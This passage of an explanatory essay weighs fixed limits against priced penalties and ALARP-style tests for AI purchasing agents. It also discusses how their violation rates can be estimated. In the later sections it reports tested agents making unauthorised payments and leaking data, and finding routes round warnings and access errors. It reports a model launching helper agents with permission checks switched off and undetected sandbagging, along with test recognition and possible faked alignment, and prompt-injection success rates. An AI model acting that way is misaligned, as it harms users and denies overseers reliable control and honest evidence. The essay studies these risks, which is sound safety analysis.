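| Second check | 20 | £90,000 |
| Both | 8 | £105,000 |

Under a limit of 20, the cheapest lawful option is the second check alone, but the company would not choose it at any price per violation. Below £250, the company does better with neither measure. Between £250 and about £2,813, it does better with confirmations alone, and above that, with both.

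This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows mixing. The company could ask for confirmations and also run the second check on a random 62.5 per cent of payments. If the cost of the check is proportional to the number of payments it reviews, the company would average 20 unauthorised payments for £71,250, which is cheaper than checking every payment without confirmations. The matching price is about £2,813. But at that price the company would be equally content to check all payments, none, or 62.5 per cent of them, so the price alone wouldn't ensure an average of 20.

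A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), explains why this problem is common. Under a limit, the best policy may have to randomise, whereas with a single combined reward there is always a best policy that does not. The post adds that randomising is hard to defend in many applications because it raises questions of accountability. For example, a customer who lost £500 would not be reassured to hear that the company had chosen at random not to check her payment.

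*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no fixed reward can ensure that an agent meets its requirements. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. If the reward for being in the two regions is too low, the agent spends half its time in the middle and can neglect one of the regions. If the reward for one region is high enough, the agent stays there forever. At the exact reward in between, the required behaviour scores no better than any other.

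Their solution is to keep adjusting the rewards while the agent works, raising the reward for a region when the agent falls behind on visits to it. Each policy the agent switches between would break the requirement if followed permanently, but the agent's long-run average meets it. The purchasing company could do something similar by raising its internal charge for unauthorised payments whenever the year's count ran ahead of schedule. It would meet its annual budget, but it would protect customers better in some months than in others.

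In practice, developers also have trouble finding the right penalty. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one category had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed penalties spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 per cent, and the other six overshot the target, pushing it to 75 per cent or more. A method that adjusted the penalty during training hit the target at 15 of 20 settings. It also classified 84 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a fixed penalty that worked. They recommend fixed penalties for preferences and limits for non-negotiable requirements.

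### Limits that give way

A developer doesn't have to choose between a rigid limit and a fixed price. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, treat a limit as a starting point that training can loosen. The developer chooses the initial limit and a relaxation cost h(u), which is the charge for exceeding the limit by u. The charge is zero when u is zero and increases with u. The training software then loosens the limit until the performance gained from a little more slack equals the extra charge for it:

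h′(u) = λ

Here h′(u) is the rate at which the relaxation cost rises, and λ is the shadow price at the loosened limit. A linear relaxation cost gives a fixed penalty per violation, and one that is infinite for any excess gives a hard limit, provided that some model can meet it.

Suppose the purchasing company starts with a limit of 20 and sets h(u) = £22.50 × u². The charge for one more violation is then about £45 × u, which is £450 when the agent is 10 over the limit and £1,125 when it is 25 over. If the second check is the only safeguard, and the company can run it on any share of payments, the three approaches allow these numbers of unauthorised payments:

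| Yearly cost of checking every payment | Cost per violation prevented | Fixed limit of 20 | Fixed price of £1,500 | Resilient limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £36,000 | £450 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| £90,000 | £1,125 | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| £180,000 | £2,250 | 20 | 100 | 70 |

The steps in ALARP are much the same. A company starts from a strict standard and works out how much it would save by doing less. It may do less only if the saving exceeds the extra harm multiplied by the disproportion factor. Because HSE's factor rises with the risk, the charge for each further violation also rises, as it does in resilient learning. To reproduce ALARP for the purchasing agent, a developer would set h′(u) to £500 times the factor. With a constant factor of 3, h′(u) would equal the fixed price of £1,500.

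The relaxation cost in the table would not satisfy an inspector. When the check costs £36,000, it prevents £500 of harm for every £450 spent, so even a cost-benefit test would require the company to use it on every payment. The resilient limit still allows 30 unauthorised payments because the relaxation cost of the first few is too low. ALARP also has a band of unacceptable risk, whereas a resilient limit can keep loosening unless the developer makes h rise without bound.

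Someone still has to choose the relaxation cost, h. Hounie and colleagues call it "user-defined", and other researchers say the user also provides the limit in the original problem. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which extends the method to agents that learn by trial and error, says limits are hard to choose because the trade-off between reward and compliance is undefined. The relaxation cost defines that trade-off, but the software can't determine what it should be. If the law doesn't specify it, the developer will. Under ALARP, the company does the calculation, but HSE publishes values for some of the harms and rules of thumb for the disproportion factor, and a court can reject the result.

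Loosening limits where they are hardest to meet can also be unfair. Hounie and colleagues tested their method, which uses such "resilient" limits, on a model trained jointly by many clients, each with its own data. The model had to perform about as well for every client as it did on average. They compared clients under the resilient limit with clients of the same rank under a rigid one, from best to worst. Across four tests, between 77 and 94 per cent of clients did better with the resilient limit. The largest gain in accuracy was 4.8 points, but the largest loss was 23.3. The researchers say the method should sacrifice outliers to benefit the majority.

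If the 20 customers with an unusual type of bank account were hard to protect, the method would relax their protection first. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies the same approach to individual training examples for language models, and with a quadratic cost it also allows the most slack on the requirements that are hardest to enforce. HSE limits each person's risk so that no one is left at high risk just because they are hard to protect.

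### When the estimates are wrong

A regulator might set a limit of 20 unauthorised payments expecting the check to cost £90,000, and then find that it costs £180,000. The company would waste money, because it would have to spend £2,250 to prevent each £500 loss. If the regulator had made the same mistake but set a price of £1,500 per unauthorised payment, the company would pay the price because the check would cost more. There would then be more victims, with 100 unauthorised payments instead of 20.

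The better choice depends on how harm grows with the number of violations. If the extra 80 payments do £500 of harm each, spending £180,000 to avoid £40,000 of harm is a poor use of money. But suppose banks would block the agent after 50 unauthorised payments, leaving 20,000 customers without a service they relied on. The fifty-first payment would do far more harm than the fiftieth, and a limit below 50 would be much safer than a price that somebody might have set too low.

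Uncertainty can also break the mathematical equivalence. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies agents that must stay within a limit even under the worst of several possible models of the world. It gives an example with a duality gap that disappears when the uncertain probability becomes known. Developers of new agents usually have to plan for conditions they can't predict, so they shouldn't assume that some penalty per violation is exactly equivalent to a limit.

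### Limits that bind at any price

A large enough benefit can outweigh any finite price. If an agent were valuable enough, its owner could pay £1,500 for each of a million unauthorised payments and still profit. HSE's unacceptable band is meant to rule out such trade-offs except in unusual circumstances.

Paternain and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover a limit of zero. It requires a policy that stays below the limit, and no agent can commit fewer than zero violations. A matching penalty may still exist in some of these problems, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one. Ramirez and colleagues observe that a penalty multiplier that keeps rising without end often means the agent cannot meet the constraint. People who think no benefit can justify some violations would take that as a reason to give the agent less to do rather than raise the penalty further.

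### The same safeguards under a different duty

A fixed limit and a cost test that require the same safeguards today can require different ones when a cheaper safeguard appears. If a new filter could stop 15 of the remaining 20 unauthorised payments for £600 per payment stopped, a cost test with a disproportion factor of 2 would require it, but a limit of 20 would not. The regulator could make the two match again by lowering the limit to 5, but would have to lower it again whenever safeguards became cheaper.

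The burden of proof can differ too. Suppose the company kept such poor records that nobody knows whether its agent made 15 unauthorised payments last year or 25. A regulator who accused it of exceeding a limit of 20 would normally have to prove at least 21. Under an ALARP duty, the company has the burden of proof, so without records it would probably lose, as the National Coal Board did in *Edwards*. A legislature could remove this difference by requiring companies to prove that they had kept within a limit.

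Outsiders can argue about a limit more easily than about a penalty, and Ramirez and colleagues add that a limit is also harder to relax unnoticed. Raising a limit is a visible change, whereas a developer can pass off a lower penalty as routine tuning. To check a company's use of a penalty, a regulator needs to know what each safeguard costs and what it would prevent, and the company holds most of that information.

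### Comparing different kinds of violation

When a regulator limits two kinds of violation, the Lagrangian has a multiplier for each:

L(π, λ₁, λ₂) = E[R] − λ₁(E[C₁] − d₁) − λ₂(E[C₂] − d₂)

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* describes the multipliers as "conversion factors" that merge several rewards into one. Suppose a regulator allows 20 unauthorised payments and five leaks of customers' addresses, and that at those limits preventing one more unauthorised payment costs £1,125 and preventing one more leak costs £9,000. The regulator is then treating a leak as eight times as important as an unauthorised payment, perhaps without knowing it.

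If the regulator thinks a leak is only twice as bad as an unauthorised payment, it has chosen its limits badly. Allowing one more leak would free £9,000, enough to prevent eight more unauthorised payments, which it considers as bad as four leaks. A regulator that sets separate limits doesn't have to state an exchange rate between leaks and payments, but its choices still imply one. Unless someone calculates that rate, nobody will notice when it is absurd or when two regulators use very different ones.

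Cost tests make explicit how much of one thing is traded for another. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to assessing policies, counts prosperity, justice, security, the environment and health as parts of a single "social value". But HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* says that a policy whose ratio of benefits to costs is below one is not automatically poor value for money, and that the guide does not endorse fixed thresholds for the ratio.

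### The value of preventing a fatality

The most developed attempt to price a serious harm is the value of preventing a fatality (VPF), which British regulators use to decide how much a company should spend on saving lives. Wolff explains in *What is the value of preventing a fatality?* that the VPF is the combined value of a small reduction in risk for a very large number of people, and that officials do not present it as the price of a life.

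Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £17 to reduce their own risk of death this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £1.7 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the VPF is £1.7 million. This is close to the £1,694,000 that HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives as the human cost of a fatal injury at work, in 2025 prices. HSE adds £570,000 for lost output and other financial costs, for a total of £2,264,000.

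Researchers usually ask people what they would pay, and the answers are unreliable. *On the contingent valuation of safety and the safety of contingent valuation* reports two studies in which people discussed the issues in groups beforehand and could revise their answers. Their answers still barely responded to the size of the safety improvement, and they changed with the wording of the question. If the same 100,000 people would also pay just £17 for a reduction three times as large, the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) would fall to about £567,000.

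Another method splits the question into easier parts. A researcher might ask someone how much she would pay to avoid a certain injury, and then what risk of death she would accept in an operation that would otherwise cure it. If she would pay £1,000 and accept a risk of 1 in 1,000, the implied value of preventing a death is £1 million. If she would accept only 1 in 2,000, it is £2 million. Few people can tell those two risks apart by instinct. *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2020) recommends this kind of chained method for a new survey, but acknowledges concerns that it magnifies people's uncertainty about their own preferences.

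Britain needs a new survey because, as Chilton and colleagues report, its official VPF rests on a "very small" one from the 1990s. The old survey produced a value of £1 million in 1997 prices, which the government later updated. Thomas (2019) puts the sample at 167 people and says the VPF "has now lost credibility". He prefers the J-value, a method of assessing safety spending with actuarial and economic data instead of opinions. In its *Review of the J-value literature* (2009), NERA Economic Consulting called the early papers on that method "useful and impressive", but thought their data could have shown more simply how much the implied VPF varied between regulators.

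The London Economic, a news site, reports on a study that would raise the British figure from about £1.8 million to £8.59 million. At a disproportion factor of 10, a company might then have to spend £86 million instead of £18 million to prevent one death.

Estimates for a year of life vary even more. Chilton and colleagues found published values from £216 to £230,113. The British government also uses different figures in different settings. The RPC, the committee that reviews the government's assessments of regulation, compares values for a year of life in perfect health in *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025). The health department used £70,000 when it assessed raising the legal age for buying tobacco, while NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service, generally used £20,000 to £30,000. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and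 health improvements* (2026) proposes a framework to help departments make consistent decisions.

A disputed figure can still be useful. People who disagree about a safety measure can all look up HSE's £2,264,000, recalculate with a higher value and see whether the decision changes.

### Harms without an official value

HSE's list covers deaths, injuries and ill health, so it can't be used for most of what an AI agent does wrong. A regulator can measure in pounds the direct loss from an unauthorised payment, but has no comparable figure for a privacy breach, a lie or a deleted file.

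Lost data is probably the easiest of these to value. If an agent deletes a company's sales records, the company can add up what it spent rebuilding them and the business it lost in the meantime. But the only copy of a family's photographs can't be replaced, so it has no replacement cost to measure, although the family might pay a great deal to get it back.

The harm from a privacy breach varies much more from person to person. Most customers would be annoyed if an agent revealed their home address, but it could be disastrous for someone hiding from a violent former partner. An average across all customers would be a poor measure of that person's risk. Survey respondents already find it hard to value a simple change in their risk of death, and to value a privacy breach they also have to imagine what strangers might do with the information years later.

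The harm of deception is even harder to price, because a survey of what people would pay to avoid a lie, or accept in return for one, wouldn't measure the harm it does. A shopkeeper might pay £5 to avoid being lied to, or she might pay nothing because she thinks she is already owed honesty. If the researcher asked what payment would make the lie acceptable, she might refuse to name a sum.

A regulator could still put mistaken payments and lost business records on a common scale, in one cost test, and set separate limits for leaks of sensitive information and for lies. It could also calculate and publish the shadow price of each limit. It would then have to explain a very high price for one kind of leak, which might result from a badly chosen limit or from the regulator's strong belief that people are entitled to privacy.

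### What would settle the dispute

Better information would settle part of this question. If companies published the cost of every safeguard they had considered and the number of violations it would prevent, anyone could work out the price per violation prevented that a limit implies, and how many violations a given price would allow. Surveys could test whether people can compare different kinds of violation. Researchers could ask how many unauthorised £500 payments would be as bad as one leaked medical record, then ask again in different words. If the answers stayed roughly the same, a regulator could use them to weigh one kind of violation against another, but if they varied as much as the published values for a year of life, it would do better to keep a separate limit for each kind.

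The rest is a disagreement about values, which would become clear if we asked supporters of the fixed limit whether the company should still have to install the second check at ten times the cost. Those who say no have a price in mind and ought to state it. A better cost estimate won't persuade those who say yes because they believe customers are entitled to that protection whatever it costs. Supporters of ALARP can similarly be asked how many violations would be too many even if preventing them would bankrupt the company, and any who can name a number believe in a limit too.

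## Whether an agent's violation rate can be known well enough

A limit on violations and a cost test both require someone to count violations. After a year of use, the purchasing agent's owner can do this fairly well. An owner who finds 100 unauthorised payments in 1,000,000 tasks can be 95 per cent confident that the long-run rate is between about 81 and 122 per million. But a regulator would like to know the rate before the agent makes any payments, and some violations are too serious to wait for a hundred of them before estimating the rate.

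### The rule of three

Suppose testers run an agent through n tasks and find no violations. They can't conclude that the rate is zero, but they can work out how high it could plausibly be. If each task independently has a probability p of a violation, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, the highest plausible rate is the one that would leave only a 5 per cent chance of a clean run:

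(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the number of clean trials that testers need to support a claim about the rate:

| Claim | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 50,000 (20 unauthorised payments a year) | 150,000 |
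| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3,000,000,000 |

An agent that only just meets its limit will nearly always fail such a test. If its true rate is 1 in a million, it has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3 million tasks without a violation. To have an even chance, its true rate must be less than a quarter of the limit. If the testers find a single violation, they need about 4.7 million tasks in total to support the same claim.

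The rule also assumes that testers notice every violation. If their detector misses one in three, 3 million apparently clean trials support a limit of 1.5 violations per million rather than 1. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Testers might reach 3 million trials by running 1,000 shopping scenarios 3,000 times each. But if the agent's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, these are closer to 1,000 independent trials, and the testers could claim only that fewer than about 1 scenario in 333 leads to a violation.

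### Why testing was not enough for aircraft

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that is allowed at most a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

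Fixing bugs along the way doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as researchers removed its first six bugs. If that trend continued, the researchers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. Someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To expect a billion hours without failure, that person would need to have already seen a billion. Many faults also cause errors very rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems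 in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years or so of running.

Purchasing agents are easier to test than flight software. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can check a slow system if they can run it much faster than in real life, and a company can run thousands of simulated purchases at once. If each cost 10p, 3 million would cost £300,000, which a large developer could afford. Testing for a rate of 1 in a billion would take 3 billion purchases and cost £300 million. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but that this raises the question of whether the simulation and the method of judging its results can be trusted.

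### How other engineers make up for the missing evidence

Aviation and process engineers have always used other methods alongside tests of whole systems. They collect failure data on individual parts, such as pumps and valves, and combine the data in a model of the whole system. They add backup parts in case one fails. They build in margins, for example by making a vessel strong enough for far more pressure than it will normally hold. Their design rules favour simplicity and small changes to proven designs.

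Agents lack most of this. A margin works for steel because slightly more pressure usually causes only slightly more strain. Software has no such continuity, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that particular, non-obvious combinations of events cause it to fail. An agent might handle a million checkout pages correctly and then misread one that contains an unusual sentence. A language model also has no separate parts with known failure rates that an engineer could add up.

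Spare copies also help less with software, because a second copy contains the same mistakes. Engineers have tried having separate teams write different versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, two of them would fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately can get the same ones wrong.

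Aviation therefore certifies software largely by how its makers developed it. Littlewood and Strigini criticised this approach for demanding a tiny failure probability and then accepting evidence that could not establish it. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a similar problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that the standard's users still could not agree on what following it proved about a system's reliability.

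The advice in Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* is easier to apply to agents. The paper recommends designing a system so that engineers can check it, with few interacting parts whose failures are simple to model. A spending cap on the purchasing agent's payment card fits this advice, because a few lines of ordinary software can enforce it. Suppose the agent attempts an unauthorised payment above the cap in 1 task out of 10,000, and the cap fails to stop such a payment 1 time in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, an unauthorised payment above the cap gets through about once in 100 million tasks. The company could support that claim with roughly 30,000 failure-free trials of each part instead of 300 million of the whole system. But the calculation would be worthless if the agent learned to get around the cap by splitting a £180 order into two payments of £90.

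### What tests of current agents have found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published in September, includes some of the most relevant figures for purchasing. OpenAI tested agents in realistic versions of email, browsing, sales and project management software. It made the tasks deliberately treacherous, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but always left a safe way to finish. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to ask for the user's approval. These are the percentages with a bad outcome for Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

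| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Leak of data | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions with the policy is 430 times the purchasing agent's 1 in 10,000. OpenAI chose the tasks to cause trouble, so that ratio may not hold in ordinary shopping. The table is better evidence of how much the instructions matter. The same policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by four-fifths but did not reduce Astra's leaks. OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials beside the zeros, so the true rates may be above zero. If there were 1,000 trials, the rate of destructive actions could still be 0.3 per cent.

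The violation rate also depends on the kind of restriction the agent meets. When a second model refused permission for a command, Astra never tried to get round the refusal. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the software it was using, Astra looked for another way to finish the task in 19 per cent of runs, and Sol did so in 64 per cent. OpenAI describes these situations as mostly low-stakes, but a company that tested Astra only on refused commands would have reported no violations.

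Figures from real use are much lower. Anthropic reported in September that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found one kind of unsafe run in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. In these runs, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the model launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off. This rate is close to the purchasing agent's, but a completion is a single response, and one task may need many. If a task took 50 completions, a rate of 1 in 10,000 completions could affect 1 task in 200. OpenAI has monitored tens of millions of its own coding agents' runs, and *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* puts each of the most common kinds of misbehaviour at under 1 per cent of traffic. A monitor can miss an unknown number of violations, so its count is a minimum.

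Outside testers have concentrated on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack an agent that reads it. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 selected attacks. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.0 per cent against Sol. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that in an earlier benchmark with 19 scenarios, run with the UK AI Security Institute, a single attempt succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time against Anthropic's Mythos Preview and about 18 per cent against its Opus 4.6.

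### Forecasting failures nobody has seen yet

Testers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close the agent came to a violation. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so a request that produced a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each request will produce a harmful answer, either by sampling many answers or by using the probabilities the model assigns to words. Much of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities of harm, and those probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows.

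Suppose that in a typical batch of 100 orders, the riskiest order has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an unauthorised payment, and in a batch of 1,000 the riskiest has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so ten times as many orders multiplied the exponent by three-quarters. Under the pattern that Jones and colleagues found, each further tenfold increase does the same:

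| Number of orders | Exponent | Chance of a violation on the riskiest order |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | −3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 1 in 18 |

The testers could make this forecast without seeing any unauthorised payments in an ordinary run of the 1,000 orders. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, so one odd request can shift the forecast.

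They tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using between 100 and 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a regulator could still tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million. The method had been checked only for increases in requests of up to a thousandfold, and it assumes that later requests are of the same kind as those tested.

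OpenAI researchers have since tried to make the test more like real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past conversations with ChatGPT, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and compared their forecasts with what happened after each release.

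Most of Williams and colleagues' forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84 per cent of cases. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model did about as well overall. The worst forecast was for a model that used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, which better engineering might remove.

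Such differences are a bigger problem for agents, because a simulated purchase needs a simulated shop that responds believably. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the responses of software tools in about 120,000 internal coding runs. When the imitating model had access to the original code and records of past responses, a model asked to identify the real run chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as chance. Without that access, it chose the simulated run only 11.6 per cent of the time.

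Even a perfect simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky situations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, which works well for dangers that somebody has already thought of. Free trials account for 70 of the purchasing agent's 100 unauthorised payments per million tasks. Suppose they make up only 5 per cent of its tasks. A random sample of 10,000 tasks would contain about one unauthorised payment, while a sample of 10,000 free trials would contain about 14. The testers would multiply the free-trial rate by 5 per cent to get 70 per million tasks.

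### Updates and shared faults

A chemical plant may run for decades with much the same equipment, so evidence about it accumulates. An agent's owner may have to start collecting evidence again whenever the developer changes the model. The purchasing agent would need nearly eight weeks of real use to complete 150,000 tasks without a violation, so the company would never finish if a new model arrived every six weeks.

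Updates often help. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that failures on one Anthropic test of destructive actions fell from 25.0 per cent to 8.2 and then 0.8 over three models. But updates don't improve everything at once. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and they give a formula for how much confidence a good record justifies. If all n earlier products succeeded, and an observer knows nothing else, the next has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. By that formula, after ten good updates the eleventh would still have a 1 in 12 chance of breaking the limit.

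New uses can also make old results out of date, even if the model hasn't changed. Less than four weeks after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works all day without supervision will encounter situations that a short test did not include.

Copies of an agent share their faults, which can weaken safeguards as well as make accidents larger. The purchasing company's second check still lets through 20 unauthorised payments a year. A third check that missed one in five of those, independently of the second, would leave 4. But if it ran on the same model as the second and misread the same web pages, it might leave all 20. The company can't work out how many would remain from the checks' separate scores, but it can find out by testing them together.

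### Attackers and tests that a model recognises

Fraudsters, unlike corrosion in pipes, seek out the weakest target. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of the hidden instructions in the company's internal tests, so about 1 in 476 succeeded. At that rate, if attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker could then use the same trick on every copy of Astra. An agent's violation rate therefore depends partly on how many people attack it and how much they stand to gain, which a test before release can't measure.

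Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of work by other copies of the same model and asked whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of records from every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The figure for their simulated conversations was 5.1 per cent, which is the best argument for using real traffic. A perfect score is harder to interpret when a model can spot a test, although that ability doesn't prove that the model behaves better during one.

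Astra's most striking test result shows why an agent's violation rate is hard to know. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking puzzles and planted an easier, forbidden way to get an answer. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted by Transformer, did not find it encouraging that specific kinds of misbehaviour had fallen from a high rate to about zero. The blog post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that OpenAI's tests are not convincing evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol. Its author can't rule out that Astra is faking good behaviour, and thinks that even if it isn't, it could pass many of the tests without being better aligned.

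When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra received about half as many serious warnings as Sol. This is a smaller improvement than on the artificial test, which could mean that Astra behaved better mainly because it recognised tests, or that training removed flagrant cheating but left milder overreach. OpenAI writes that the zero on the artificial test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. It also found that when researchers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without its monitors noticing.

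### Teams of agents

Many companies now divide work among several agents, and tests of a single agent may not reliably predict how a team behaves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers), all running on the same model. The study repeated the comparison with five Anthropic models, with about 30 runs for each arrangement.

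In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose between safety and money. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two older models and 5 or less with the other two. In the second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 12 to 17 points with the other four models but only 3 with Mythos Preview, so neither task's result could have been predicted from the other's.

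Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team kept to their own part of the program, and often no agent tested the finished system or fixed the harm it would do. Averaged over the models, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fitted the news task less well. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help in either task. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

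These were choices between conflicting goals, so the scores are not violation rates, and 30 runs are too few to reveal anything rare. But the scores are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to treat agents like valves, testing each one separately and calculating the safety of the whole system from the results. If one agent chose the printer paper, another checked the terms and a third paid, the company would have to test all three together, and test them again if it added a fourth.

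### Using uncertain estimates with a margin

Supporters of numerical limits can reply that process safety has never had precise estimates either. HSE warns that accident estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten, and its inspectors still use them with cautious inputs. A regulator could do the same for agents. If forecasts were usually within a factor of five, the regulator could enforce a limit of 20 unauthorised payments a year by approving only agents with a forecast of 4 or fewer. It would have to require a forecast below 1 to guard against an error as large as the worst one for GPT-5.4.

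The reply is convincing for violations that are common and reversible, because the company would soon find out in real use if its forecast was wrong. If the agent's true rate were 100 a year, it would make about eight unauthorised payments in the first month, whereas a limit of 20 a year implies fewer than two. The company could then withdraw the agent and refund all the affected customers, who would have lost a few thousand pounds in total. It could also start with a few customers and add more as the evidence grew.

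That is a much worse way to learn about an agent that handles prescriptions. A margin also protects people only if somebody knows roughly how large the error can be. Engineers have decades of data on how far off their estimates of pipe failures are, but nobody has comparable data on what happens when a fraudster discovers a new attack. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that where evidence for a strict target is out of reach, society could accept a looser one, at least early in a system's life. They thought this should be an open political decision about acceptable risk, not disguised by claiming more than the tests had shown.

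### Checking forecasts against what happens

Developers could largely settle the question by publishing a forecast for each kind of violation before every release, then counting violations afterwards by the same method. OpenAI has come closest with ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but they had updated their method after the model's release and analysed the three earlier releases retrospectively. Four releases of a chatbot are too few to show how large a margin a regulator needs for agents with access to money. Each forecast should state the number of trials and cover the teams of agents and the tools that customers will use. Testers should also plant known violations in the records to measure how many the monitors miss, and hire attackers who are free to change their methods. Outsiders would need enough access to check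 the results.

If 19 out of 20 forecasts then came within a factor of five of the real rate, including after major updates, a regulator could set a limit and a margin with some confidence. If forecasts kept missing by a factor of 20 or more, a limit on the rate would offer little protection against serious harm. The regulator would do better to restrict what the agent can do, for example by capping each payment and its total daily spending.

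## Whether any institution could hold an AI company to the number

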